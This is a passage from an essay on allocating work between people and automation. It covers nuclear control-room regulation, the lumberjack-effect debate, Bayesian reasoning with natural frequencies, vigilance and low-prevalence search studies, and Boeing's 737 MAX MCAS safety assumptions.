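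In a tube rupture scenario, the testers might record how long the crew took to isolate the correct steam generator, whether the reactor stayed cool, how heavy the workload was, and whether the operators' understanding of the plant matched its actual condition. The applicant decides beforehand which measures determine whether the design passes and which only help explain the result. If a crew fails, the applicant must correct the problem by changing the displays, the procedures, the training or the allocation itself. The NRC expects the owner to keep the allocation analysis up to date until the plant is decommissioned.

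### Automating one stage at a time

The NRC's levels apply to a function as a whole. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) proposed choosing a separate level for each of the function's four stages, from gathering information to acting. In a tube rupture, the stages are reading the instruments on every steam generator, working out which one is leaking, deciding to isolate it, and closing the valves. A designer could automate the readings completely, have the computer name the steam generator most likely to be leaking, leave the decision to isolate it to the crew, and then have the computer close the valves.

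This is a real advance on the 1951 list, but it still treats judgment as a human strength. As Dickerson and colleagues describe it, the model favours automating lower-level work such as perception, which the 1951 list assigned to people, and leaving people higher-level work such as decisions. Nearly all the papers they reviewed on keeping operators involved recommend that people retain authority over decisions, which Dickerson and colleagues attribute to machines' lack of judgment and expertise.

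That explanation may not hold for much longer. A better reason to leave the decision to the crew is that they are accountable for it, even if a computer decides better. But this is an argument about who should have authority, and a designer who relies on it shouldn't expect better decisions as a result.

Levels of automation are also hard to measure in a working plant. In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018), Jamieson and Skraaning reanalysed a 1998 simulator experiment from the Halden Reactor Project, an international research programme in Norway. Two process experts and a nuclear engineer had classified six realistic scenarios by their level of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to reproduce the classification from records of how many automatic devices were active, for how long, and how much the operators did by hand. None of their formulas matched the experts' classes,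 and they could justify almost any class for a scenario by changing the formula. They suggested, as a pessimistic interpretation, that nobody can separate the level of automation from the work itself. The concept may also work reasonably well for a single device but badly for a plant running many at once.

### Moving functions during operation

With dynamic allocation, the division of work changes while the system is running. After a tube rupture, automation could take over the steps that isolate the steam generator, which written procedures already dictate, and leave the operators free for harder decisions. On a quiet night, it could give tasks back to them so that they stay alert and keep their skills up.

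Researchers have proposed triggering a change in allocation based on the operator's performance, physiological measurements, the rate at which tasks arrive, or workload limits worked out in advance. Dickerson and colleagues describe an assembly job in which an algorithm first divides the work between a person and a robot according to how demanding each task is, then tracks the person's speed and errors. If the person slows down or makes too many mistakes, the algorithm gives the robot more of the work until the person recovers.

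Dynamic allocation, which transfers functions between the operator and the computer during operation, addresses the complaint that the Fitts list gives each function permanently to one side. Dickerson and colleagues report that 111 of the 123 papers in their review dealt with keeping operators involved, and that all 111 favoured dynamic over static allocation. This agreement is surprising because each transfer creates work. Most of the papers favour letting the operator control the transfers, which avoids surprises but requires another decision when the operator has the least time for it. If the computer controls them, the operator has to notice that it has taken over a valve they were responsible for a minute ago. A 2022 NRC study found the agency's own guidance insufficient for reviewing what triggers a transfer and how roles change in such systems.

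Dynamic allocation also relies on assumptions about strengths. Some of the reviewed papers leave uncertain or complex tasks to people, on the grounds that people make better use of context. Baber, Waterson and colleagues (2024), in *Incorporating a ‘ladder of trust’ into dynamic Allocation of Function*, score each team member from 0 to 3 on how well they can perform each function, and acknowledge that in a sense this follows the Fitts list. If the other members have too little trust in the most suitable member, the function can go to the next most suitable. However, the scores are the researchers' own assumptions, and the team was four simulated agents in a maze.

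### Whether more automation makes failures worse

Most of the literature that Dickerson and colleagues reviewed recommends a moderate level of automation, at which the machine either acts after the operator approves or acts and gives the operator time to intervene. Much of the case against automating further depends on what human factors researchers call the lumberjack effect, named for the idea that taller trees fall harder. More automation is supposed to help while it works but leave the operator worse off when it fails.

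The main evidence is an analysis by Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014), who pooled 18 experiments that had varied the degree of automation. Each experiment had to measure performance while the automation worked, and either performance after an unexpected failure or situation awareness, meaning the operator's grasp of what the system is doing. With more automation, routine performance improved and workload fell, but situation awareness and performance after failures got worse. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues later acknowledged that the lack of studies with real operators in complex settings was an obvious drawback.

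Jamieson and Skraaning looked for the trade-off in three earlier nuclear simulator studies. In two of them, a computer helped people carry out written procedures, and the experimenters varied how much of the work it did.

| Study | Participants | What varied | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDF simulator, France, 2002 | Mostly engineers, working alone | Degree of procedure automation | Routine work more efficient with automation ($F(2,10)=6.80$, $p<0.014$); no effect on failure performance, awareness or workload |
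| Halden simulator, Norway, 2002 | Eight licensed crews | Manual procedures and three degrees of automation | Awareness rose with automation ($F(3,63)=2.68$, $p=0.05$); no expected effect on failure performance or workload; more self-reported out-of-the-loop problems ($F(3,63)=5.12$, $p<0.01$) |
| Halden simulator, Norway, 2009 | Operators supporting an automatic start-up to half power | Displays, staffing and scenario complexity, with high automation throughout | 17 probable cases of operators losing track; the expected loss of performance did not appear |

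The French experiment is weak evidence. Its degrees of freedom imply only about six participants if each of them worked under every condition, and none of them had to use the procedure system. Jamieson and Skraaning's comparison table lists them as licensed operators, but another of their slides describes most of them as engineers. The 2009 study had no condition with less automation to compare against. That leaves the 2002 Halden experiment, which Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) published as *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*. They concluded that the lumberjack model is of little use to designers of complex systems.

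Wickens and colleagues replied that the lumberjack effect concerns failures of the automation itself, whereas in these scenarios a valve in the plant's pressure relief system failed to close and the procedure system kept working. To test the effect, the procedure system should have stopped, suggested a wrong step or missed a critical fact. A working procedure system may well make a stuck valve easier to deal with, and the more the system does, the more it may help.

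This criticism of the experiment seems right, although it relies on a narrow idea of failure. Skraaning (2024), in *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants*, separates elementary failures, in which the automation's own hardware, power or logic breaks down, from systemic ones, in which the automation may work as designed but use bad sensor data or keep operators from noticing a broken component. A stuck valve might count as systemic if the procedure system carried on without detecting it. Skraaning's institute has since planned experiments on systemic failures, testing operators one at a time in a small modular reactor simulator.

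The two sides also disagreed about whether the Halden questionnaire measured operators' awareness. Operators used it to identify which plant parameters were important. Wickens and colleagues objected that an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. Jamieson and Skraaning had already defended the questionnaire because its results had varied between scenarios in another Halden experiment. That variation shows that the questionnaire measures something, but not that it measures knowledge of the plant's current state, which an operator needs to take over.

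Wickens and colleagues thought the operators' reports of being out of the loop deserved more weight. They are probably right, because licensed operators have some idea of when they are losing track, though they may also dislike a new system. Another criticism was that the experiment had not measured routine performance, so it could test only half of the trade-off.

Finally, eight crews may be too few to find an effect. If each crew supplies one score per condition, a comparison of two conditions has an 80% chance of detecting a change only if the average change is at least about 1.2 times its standard deviation across crews. A harm half that size would usually go undetected, but could still matter a great deal in a reactor. Jamieson and Skraaning answered the criticisms in *The Harder They Fall* (2020) and kept their sceptical conclusion. They saw no reason to dismiss null results as uninformative,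 and suspected that lumberjack effects are trivially small outside the laboratory.

They are right that designers shouldn't assume a laboratory result will carry over to a control room, but they have too little data to show that the effect is absent there. A better test would give many licensed crews different degrees of automation and have the procedure system itself give each crew one wrong instruction. Each crew should get only one because a crew that has caught an error will be looking for another, while operators at a real plant may go years without seeing any.

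### How far the procedure answers the critics

In its procedure, the NRC addresses the main objection to the substitution assumption by warning that a modification can affect how well operators perform seemingly unrelated functions. Before replacing a control panel, analysts are supposed to look for notes and memory aids that operators have added to the old one, since these may reveal needs that the designers missed. They also have to identify which features of the old layout helped experienced operators in demanding situations. Idaho National Laboratory (2024) has published lessons on analysing and allocating functions in digital upgrades, acknowledging help from the operations team at Constellation Energy, a nuclear plant operator.

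The procedure is weaker at comparing alternatives, because an applicant has to show only that its allocation is acceptable, not that a different one would have been worse. A successful simulator test therefore shows that operators can do the job, but not how much they contribute to the result. The test also comes late, after the applicant has resolved the significant problems found in earlier checks. By then, moving a function from the crew to the computer may mean rewriting the software, the procedures and the training.

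### New reactor designs

In April 2025 the NRC's page for the *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model (NUREG-0711)* still listed the 2012 revision as the latest, and the main research behind its allocation chapter is about thirty years older than that revision. The regulations for new designs are more recent. According to Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026), the NRC completed a new licensing framework for advanced reactors in March 2026, more than a year ahead of its deadline. The law firm Beveridge & Diamond, in *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors*, gave its effective date as 29 April 2026. Developers can still use the older rules.

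Under the Code of Federal Regulations' section *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations*, as it stood in July 2026, applicants using the new framework must submit a function allocation. Designers can now assign safety functions to active equipment, passive features that work by gravity or natural circulation, and inherent characteristics such as a nuclear reaction that slows as the reactor heats up, so the allocation must cover these as well as people and automation. (The boundaries between these categories are not very clear. Dickerson and colleagues treat natural circulation as passive in one passage and inherent in another.) A companion section, *Design requirements*, makes the allocation part of the plant's design and requires applicants to evaluate how the design and human actions together will achieve safety.

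The framework distinguishes plants that depend on operators to limit an accident from "self-reliant" plants, which don't. For plants that depend on operators, human factors analyses must support the number and qualifications of the staff. The staffing rule for self-reliant plants doesn't repeat that requirement, but it requires enough licensed operators to monitor the reactors continuously. Operators at both kinds of plant must be able to start a shutdown immediately from wherever they are working. Someone at a self-reliant plant may therefore spend years watching a reactor that is designed to limit accidents without them, which is close to the job that Fitts's group warned against in 1951. Dickerson and colleagues suggest regular training or periods of manual control. They point to airport baggage screeners, who are shown training images among the real bags to keep them able to spot very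 rare threats.

A new reactor may remove heat by natural circulation, with no action from the control room. But this works only if the pipes are in the right state, and Dickerson and colleagues give the example of a bypass valve that someone left closed after maintenance. The human part of the function has then shifted from an operator, who would have minutes to act, to a technician, who made a mistake months earlier and may never have learned of it. Dickerson and colleagues argue that traditional allocation methods do not capture how such plants combine people, automation and passive features, and that new methods should trace how design and maintenance errors spread through the plant.

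## Experiments that keep the people and change the task

The owner of a nuclear plant tests one control room with its crews and seldom learns how the same crews would have done in a different one. Psychologists can make that comparison easily because their tasks are short and the same person can do two versions. They have done so many times for two abilities. People are supposed to be bad at one, reasoning about probability, and good at the other, detecting signals, which took the first two places in the human column of the 1951 list.

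### A test result in percentages and in people

Suppose 1% of the people who attend a screening programme have a disease. The test comes back positive for 80% of those who have it and 9.6% of those who don't. If someone tests positive, what is the chance that they have the disease?

Most people guess far too high. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, cite an earlier report in which 95 of 100 physicians put the answer between 70% and 80%. It is actually about 8%. To get there from the percentages, one needs Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. Write $D$ for having the disease and $+$ for testing positive:

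$$\Pr(D\mid +)=\frac{0.01\times 0.80}{0.01\times 0.80+0.99\times 0.096}=\frac{0.008}{0.103}\approx 0.078.$$

Out of 1,000 people, 10 have the disease, and 8 of those 10 test positive. Of the other 990, about 95 also test positive. So 8 of the 103 people who test positive have the disease, which is again 7.8%.

Researchers call such counts natural frequencies. They are the numbers a doctor would collect by seeing patients one after another, without deciding beforehand how many sick and how many healthy people to see. A reader who has them can ignore the 1%, because the 8 and the 95 already reflect it.

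Gigerenzer and Hoffrage gave 15 problems like this one to 60 students at the University of Salzburg, none of whom knew Bayes' theorem. Each student solved every problem twice, in sessions a week apart, once with percentages and once with counts. The experimenters also varied how much of the arithmetic they did for the students. An answer counted as correct only if both the number and the written working were right.

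| Students | Percentage version | Correct | Count version | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 1% have the disease; 80% of them and 9.6% of the rest test positive | 16% | 103 people test positive; 8 people test positive and have the disease | 50% |
| Second group | 10.3% test positive; 0.8% test positive and have the disease | 28% | 10 of 1,000 have the disease; 8 of those 10 and 95 of the other 990 test positive | 46% |

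The second group's improvement is harder to discount than the first group's, because the first group's count version almost gave them the answer. The second group's percentage version needed only one division, 0.8 by 10.3, while their count version needed an addition first. The same students still did much better with the counts.

The benefit seems to come from using whole numbers of people, and wording a percentage as a frequency isn't enough. In a second experiment, with 15 students in Konstanz, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage compared single-event probabilities ("the probability is 1%") with relative frequencies ("1% of people"). The students gave 540 answers in each format, of which 66 were correct with single-event probabilities and 60 with relative frequencies.

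Gigerenzer and Hoffrage compared the mind to a pocket calculator, which gives meaningless answers if someone enters binary numbers, even when it can multiply. On this view, researchers in the earlier experiments had given people numbers in the wrong format and mistaken the resulting errors for a missing ability. Firestone's distinction between competence and performance gives the same reason to be cautious about inferring a missing ability from poor performance.

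### Most people still get it wrong

The size of the improvement depends on who is asked. McDowell and Jacobs (2016), in *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective*, pooled 90 comparisons from 30 papers and confirmed that people solve Bayesian reasoning problems more often when the problems use counts instead of percentages. Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, report that in the 2017 version of this meta-analysis, an average of 4% of answers were correct with percentages and 24% with counts, which still leaves about three-quarters wrong.

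Other results vary widely around that average. Medical students in *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks* (2015) went from 7% to 45%. Participants in the three online studies of *The impact of problem domain on Bayesian inferences* (2024) reached only 14% to 17% even with counts, and the paper concludes that researchers have often overestimated the benefit for the general population. Patience may explain some of this variation. The Salzburg students were paid volunteers who spent an average of 73 minutes on their first 15 problems, or about five minutes each, and few people filling in an online questionnaire will spend that long on one question.

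Weber and colleagues investigated where the other three quarters went wrong. Many of their participants translated the counts they were given back into percentages, which left them with the complicated formula again. Weber and colleagues attribute this to schooling, because German pupils spend years learning to calculate with probabilities, and people who have practised one method tend to keep using it when an easier one is available. The format in which people calculate may therefore matter more than the format on the page, so a designer who prints counts on a test result cannot assume that patients will calculate with them.

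A diagram can make Bayesian problems easier. *Natural frequency trees improve diagnostic efficiency in Bayesian reasoning* (2021) compared text to tree diagrams, which split a population into sick and healthy and then each branch into positive and negative results. With percentages, 6% of answers were correct from text and 22% from a tree. With counts, the figures were 42% and 60%. The tree with counts was also the quickest, with a median of just under 3 minutes per problem, compared with over 4½ minutes for either kind of text.

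Researchers have long disagreed about why counts help. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage argued that human minds evolved to handle events met one at a time, and that percentages are too recent an invention to suit them. On the rival "nested sets" account, counts help because they make it clear that the 8 sick people are among the 103 with positive results, so anything else that makes this clear should help too. The improvement from adding a tree to percentages fits this account rather well. Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson (2026), in *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise*, think both sides have concentrated too much on format. They point out that training improves performance with percentages as well as with counts, and that a small minority solve the percentage version without help. These findings are hard to reconcile with a fixed human weakness, and equally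 hard to reconcile with the idea that people already have the strength and need only the right number format to use it.

### Two hours with a clock hand

During the Second World War, British airborne radar operators searching the Bay of Biscay for German submarines missed more of them the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why. Mackworth had already published measurements when Fitts's group warned against using people as monitors.

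*Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, by Shalev, describes the experiment, in which a six-inch pointer moved around a plain white surface, one step every second. Participants had to report each time it jumped two steps at once, which happened twelve times every 20 minutes. The task would be easy for five minutes, but detection fell by about 10% within half an hour and then more gradually over the rest of the two hours, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a US National Academies chapter written with tank crews in mind. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. A 1974 review cited in the chapter found that it was usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of it in the first 15.

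Mackworth then changed the conditions:

- A half-hour break after the first 30 minutes restored detection completely.
- Some participants also had to wait for a telephone message. Waiting made them worse overall, but when the message came after an hour and urged them to try harder, their detection rose sharply.
- Others had a second display, on which an aircraft supposedly entered a danger zone after an hour. Mackworth had told them to be on high alert at that point and to expect more signals. They did no better.
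- Telling people how they were doing could reduce or remove the decline, as Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, note in their review of 75 years of this research.

The telephone call combined an interruption with encouragement, so its effect could have come from either. The failure of the danger zone suggests that the interruption mattered more, and Klein and Feltmate describe a later experiment that supports this. Participants who were interrupted for 30 seconds every five minutes showed a much smaller decline than those who watched without interruption.

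Later experimenters found more features of the task that affect vigilance. People detect more signals when the signals are stronger, last longer or come more often, and fewer when the harmless events between them come faster. In one experiment, participants practised over several hundred trials until detection became nearly automatic, and then showed no decline. How long a person can stay vigilant therefore depends heavily on the details of the job.

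### When almost every bag is harmless

Another difficulty for the radar operators, as for airport screeners, was that targets were rare. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues tested whether rarity alone makes people miss more targets. They asked people to look for tools in simulated X-ray images of luggage, and varied the share of bags that contained one. People missed 7% of the tools when half the bags contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025).

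This is the low-prevalence effect, and researchers have since found it with letters on a screen, driving hazards and medical images. Professional experience gives little protection. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) note in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* that experiments have found it in trained radiologists and in officers of the US Transportation Security Administration.

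Miss rates from real checkpoints look much worse. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (2017) cites a rate as high as 95% for baggage screeners. But nobody gave those screeners the same bags with threats in half of them, so we can't tell how much of that failure came from the rarity of threats and how much from clever packing, hurry or poor images. The simulated bags are less realistic but give much better evidence about the effect of rarity.

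### Seeing less or saying yes less often

A screener who misses more weapons may have become worse at telling weapons from harmless objects, or more reluctant to stop a bag. Signal detection theory, which psychologists applied to vigilance research in the early 1960s, provides a separate measure of each.

Suppose that each bag gives the screener some amount of evidence for a weapon. The evidence varies from bag to bag along a bell curve, and the curve for bags with weapons lies further to the right than the curve for harmless ones. The distance between the two peaks, measured in standard deviations, is the sensitivity index $d'$ (pronounced "d prime"). It should not be confused with sensitivity in the sense of the share of targets caught, which depends on $d'$ but also on how readily the screener stops a bag. The screener stops every bag whose evidence exceeds some threshold. The criterion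 $c$ is the position of that threshold relative to the midpoint between the peaks, so a higher $c$ means a more reluctant screener. If $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$, then

$$\text{hit rate}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{2}-c\right),\qquad \text{false alarm rate}=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{d'}{2}-c\right).$$

A screener with $d'=3$, which is good discrimination, and a threshold at the midpoint, $c=0$, has a hit rate of $\Phi(1.5)$, or 93%, and so misses about 7% of weapons. If the threshold moves to $c=1$, the hit rate drops to $\Phi(0.5)$, or 69%, and misses rise to 31%, even though the screener can tell a weapon from a hairdryer just as well as before. These miss rates are almost exactly those that Wolfe and colleagues found.

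The reluctant screener does gain something. Here are the results for 10,000 bags, 100 of them with weapons:

| Criterion | Weapons missed, of 100 | Harmless bags stopped, of 9,900 | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| $c=0$ | 7 | 661 | 668 |
| $c=1$ | 31 | 61 | 92 |
| $c=1.5$ | 50 | 13 | 63 |

Someone who wanted only to make as few mistakes as possible would set the threshold near 1.5 and miss half the weapons. That sounds perverse, but it follows from the numbers, because with 99 harmless bags for every dangerous one, nearly all the opportunities for error are false alarms. In general, if $p$ is the share of bags with weapons, the best threshold is

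$$c^{*}=\frac{1}{d'}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\times\frac{\text{cost of a false alarm}}{\text{cost of a miss}}\right).$$

At $p=0.01$ and $d'=3$, $c=1$ is the right choice if missing a weapon is about five times as bad as searching a harmless bag, and $c=0$ if it is 99 times as bad. An airport would presumably put the ratio far higher than either. So the reluctant screener still has the ability to detect weapons, but uses it as if missing one hardly mattered, in a job where the screener has to deal with every false alarm and almost never hears about a miss.

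Most of the evidence on rare targets supports this explanation. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) describe it as a consistent finding that the misses come mainly from a shift in criterion, the threshold for stopping a bag. Todd Horowitz reached the same conclusion in an earlier meta-analysis. But people also give up searching sooner when targets are rare. Eye-tracking studies reviewed in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* (2019) found that searchers then look at fewer of the objects in each image, so they can miss a knife because they never looked at it.

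### Lapses of attention

The same question about the vigilance decrement has been open since 1963. That year, Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory reported that observers became more reluctant to respond as a watch went on, with no loss of sensitivity, while Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor reported a fall in sensitivity ($d'$). Klein and Feltmate trace the debate through the following decades and point to a third possibility, that people sometimes stop looking.

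Researchers can mistake this third possibility for either or both of the other two. Suppose our screener, with $d'=3$ and $c=0$, starts daydreaming during a quarter of the bags and clears all of them. The hit rate falls from 93% to 70% and the false alarm rate from 6.7% to 5%. Solving the two formulas for $d'$ and $c$ with these new rates gives apparent values of about 2.2 and 0.6. A researcher would conclude that the screener had become less sensitive and more reluctant to flag bags, even though neither $d'$ nor $c$ had changed for the bags the screener looked at.

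Recent work suggests that vigilance declines more because people become reluctant to report targets (response bias) and have lapses of attention than because they lose sensitivity. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, describe one analysis that found all three. In later analyses using the same method, only response bias and lapses reliably predicted the decline. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (2026) proposes that searchers mentally disengage more often when targets are rare. If so, rarity and boredom are partly the same problem. This would also help explain why breaks improve vigilance, since a break can restore attention but cannot make a blurred image clearer.

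### Remedies for missed targets

Most attempts to eliminate the low-prevalence effect have failed. Several aimed to make people search more thoroughly. Wolfe and colleagues made participants wait before they could respond, but the effect persisted. Other researchers used an eye tracker to show participants which parts of the image they had not yet looked at, or displayed half the objects at a time, and neither method helped. Filming participants made them better at finding targets in general, but they still missed a larger share of rare targets than of common ones. Experiments with two searchers per image have given conflicting results.

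The effect disappeared when experimenters asked people which object looked most like a target instead of whether a target was present. When there was a target, people often picked it. But this method flags an object in every bag. When other researchers added a second question, whether the chosen object really was a target, the effect returned. This indicates that much of the problem lies in the final yes-or-no decision.

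Wolfe and colleagues tried seven manipulations in one series, and only one increased the detection of rare targets. In that one, they interrupted the search with a short burst of trials in which half the images contained a target, and told participants after each one whether they had been right. Detection then improved on the ordinary trials too. False alarms also rose, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, as one would expect if the burst had lowered the threshold for reporting a target.

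Becker and colleagues repeated this with 102 students, who looked for a letter T among eleven slightly misshapen Ls. In the ordinary trials, one display in ten contained a T and students got no feedback. Every student did one block of 250 ordinary trials and another block that added 50 trials with feedback. For about half the students, the extra trials came in a burst in the middle of the block. For the others, the extra trials all contained a T and were scattered at random through the block. Both methods raised the hit rate on the ordinary trials ($F(1,100)=32.9$, $p<0.001$), with no significant difference between them. Students also took longer to decide that there was no T, about 3.0 seconds instead of 2.8.

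False alarms stayed below 2.2% throughout, so Becker and colleagues attributed the improvement to sensitivity, unlike the effect of the burst in Wolfe's experiment. But with false alarms that rare, a modest shift in criterion would be hard to detect, so this experiment alone doesn't rule one out. In a later experiment, they tracked eye movements and found that the extra trials directed people's eyes towards objects resembling the target, without changing their decision criterion or the number of objects they inspected.

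The pictures of guns and bombs that airports mix in with real bags work in much the same way, since a screener who spots one learns at once that it was only a test. The authorities use them mainly for training and to check on individual screeners, but they may also help screeners catch real weapons. There are two reasons not to expect too much:

- Becker and colleagues found that the benefit depended on how often the extra trials showed the matching target. People who had mostly practised on Ts did not improve as much at finding Os. Pictures of guns may therefore do little for the detection of a new kind of explosive.
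- The dose was large. With 50 extra Ts among 250 ordinary trials, the share of displays containing a target rose from 10% to 25%. An airport where one bag in a hundred held a weapon would have to insert about 32 fake ones per hundred bags to reach the same share. Smaller doses may work too, but their benefit could also be smaller.

The title of a 2016 paper on medical screening is a further warning: *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols: Inserting Catch Trials Does Not Improve Sensitivity over Double Screening*.

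### Feedback can make it worse

When targets are rare, outcome feedback teaches searchers, correctly, that the answer is nearly always no. The success of bursts with feedback therefore doesn't mean that searchers should always learn the right answer.

Caruso and colleagues review several experiments in which the effect of rarity depended on feedback. When people searched for road hazards, they missed a larger share when hazards were rare, but only if they received feedback. In a task that involved identifying abnormal blood cells, feedback made both novices and experts more reluctant to call a cell abnormal when abnormal cells were rare. Without feedback, neither group's criterion shifted significantly. Feedback can strengthen the effect of rarity, but it isn't necessary in every task, as Becker's ordinary trials show.

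When people classify things along a continuum, the absence of feedback can even have the opposite effect. As one category becomes rarer, people start to include borderline cases they would have left out earlier.

Detection seems to depend on how common people believe targets to be. The bursts worked because people got feedback only while targets were common. Other experimenters got a similar result by telling participants they had missed targets that were never there, which made them readier to report a target later. Becker and colleagues concluded from their last experiment that the extra trials work by making targets seem more frequent, not through feedback alone. A manager who posts accurate monthly statistics, such as two weapons in 400,000 bags, may therefore be making screeners worse at detecting weapons.

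### Filters change how often people see a target

When a machine sorts cases before a person checks them, it changes how often the person sees a real target. The pottery did best when its inspector tapped the mugs that the camera had passed. The calculation behind that result assumed that the inspector would still catch seven cracks in ten, even though only about one in ninety of those mugs is cracked, compared with one in ten before the camera arrived.

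If the inspector's hearing stayed as good, the threshold would have to rise by just over one standard deviation for the catch rate to fall to three in ten. Misses in Wolfe's experiment rose by about as much as a shift of one standard deviation would produce, but the targets there went from half of all bags to one in a hundred, a much bigger change than the pottery's. A rough interpolation therefore puts the inspector's catch rate at around five in ten. The pottery would then gain five mugs a day from the arrangement instead of seven, so a designer who relied on the old catch rate would have overestimated the gain by 40%.

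A filter can also help the searcher. If software could safely clear 90% of the harmless bags, the 100 weapons in 10,000 bags would reach the screener among 990 harmless ones, so about one bag in eleven would contain a weapon and the low-prevalence effect should shrink. But the remaining harmless bags would presumably be the ones that look most suspicious, which would make weapons harder to distinguish, and the screener would never see a weapon that the software cleared by mistake. To find out whether the filter helps overall, researchers would have to measure hits and false alarms on the filtered bags, with screeners who have used the filter long enough to know how often those bags contain weapons.

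### Differences between people

Changing the task doesn't make everyone equally good at it. Chapman and Liu (2009), in *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning*, gave 342 college students probability problems in both formats and found that counts mainly helped those already comfortable with numbers. The redesign raised the average but probably also widened the gap between the best and the worst. Even with counts and a tree diagram, four answers in ten were wrong. Some vigilance experiments used displays so complex that detection hardly declined over several hours, but participants still missed many signals throughout.

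Sensitivity also differs between people, but it depends only partly on the person. Practice can raise $d'$, and so can a sharper image, so a value measured with one X-ray machine doesn't carry over to the next. Even when people do the same search with the same images, some remain better than others, which affects what a designer can achieve.

Suppose two screeners each miss 31 weapons in 100. One is the reluctant screener from before, with $d'=3$ and $c=1$, who stops 61 of the 9,900 harmless bags. The other has $d'=2$ and $c=0.5$, and stops 661. A supervisor who counted only missed weapons could not tell them apart. If a burst of test images brought the first screener's threshold back to the midpoint, misses would fall to 7 and the number of harmless bags stopped would rise to 661. The second screener needs more training, a better machine or a different job, because reducing misses to 7 by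 lowering the threshold alone would mean stopping about 3,050 harmless bags, nearly a third of the queue.

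## Airline pilots as the backup for automation: the Boeing 737 MAX

Unlike a baggage screener, who knows what a gun looks like, an airline pilot may have to recognise a failure that nobody has ever described and work out how to respond in time to prevent a crash. When Boeing assessed the safety of its 737 MAX, it assumed that pilots would quickly notice and correct a malfunction in one piece of flight control software. The malfunction happened on three flights between October 2018 and March 2019. One crew landed safely, but the other two flights crashed, killing 346 people.

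The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined Boeing's assumption in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). Indonesia's accident investigators, the KNKT, gave a second-by-second account of the first crash in their *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019).

### How one sensor could keep pushing the nose down

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tend to push its nose up when the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air) is already high. If this angle gets too high, the wing stalls. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), partly so that the MAX would handle like its predecessor and pilots could switch to it without simulator training.

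MCAS moved the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail. Pilots adjust the stabiliser too, with a thumb switch on the control wheel, so that they don't have to keep pulling or pushing on the control column. This is called trimming. As Boeing first delivered it, MCAS worked as follows:

1. It became active when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps fully retracted.
2. If the angle-of-attack sensor it was using gave a reading above a threshold, it moved the stabiliser to push the nose down.
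3. The pilot could stop or reverse this movement with the thumb switch.
4. Five seconds after the pilot released the switch, MCAS started again if the reading was still high.

In a real approach to a stall, the nose drops, the angle-of-attack reading falls and MCAS puts the stabiliser back. But a broken sensor can keep giving a high reading whatever the aircraft does. The aircraft had two sensors, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one on each flight.

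MCAS moved the stabiliser about 0.27 degrees per second and could move it up to 2.5 degrees at a time, which takes just over nine seconds. The stabiliser had only 4.2 degrees of nose-down travel, so two full activations without correction would use it all up. Partial corrections only postponed this. If activation $i$ moves the stabiliser down by $d_i$ and the pilot then restores $u_i$, the error after $n$ rounds is

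$$E_n=\sum_{i=1}^{n}(d_i-u_i).$$

A pilot who restored 2 degrees of every 2.5 would be 4 degrees out after eight rounds.

Two cutout switches between the pilots disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor. The crew can then trim by turning a wheel by hand. Using these switches is a step in the "runaway stabilizer" checklist.

### What Boeing assumed

Manufacturers must rate the effects of each possible malfunction on a scale of minor, major, hazardous and catastrophic. Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as major. It assumed that pilots would notice the stabiliser moving and could hold the aircraft level with the column or the thumb switch. If the movement continued, it expected them to recognise a runaway stabiliser and follow the checklist. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, allowed manufacturers to make such assumptions, and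 Boeing, following its guidance, expected pilots to respond within 3 seconds.

Boeing did test pilots' reactions in a simulator, but the test left out most of what made the real failure difficult:

- The engineers moved the stabiliser directly, without simulating a broken sensor. The pilots therefore had none of the other alerts that a broken sensor sets off.
- According to KNKT's analysis, the simulated movement went only to 0.6 degrees, the limit at high speed, and not to 2.5 degrees, the low-speed limit that Boeing adopted later in development. The accounts conflict here, because the NTSB reports that pilots reassessed the hazard in a motion simulator after Boeing revised MCAS for low speeds, and that the rating stayed the same.
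- The tests did not include repeated activations. Boeing's engineers and test pilots had discussed them and judged them no worse than a single one, because pilots would trim each one out.

The rating also determined how reliable the hardware had to be. KNKT explains that a major failure may occur up to once in 100,000 flight hours, but a hazardous one only once in 10 million. It estimated that the MAX fleet had one sensor failure per million hours, which is acceptable for a major failure but ten times too frequent for a hazardous one. This estimate is rough, since the record of the whole 737 fleet, with 25 false stall warnings in 240 million hours, suggests a rate near one in 10 million. Boeing's assumption that pilots would cope therefore allowed it to connect MCAS to a single sensor.

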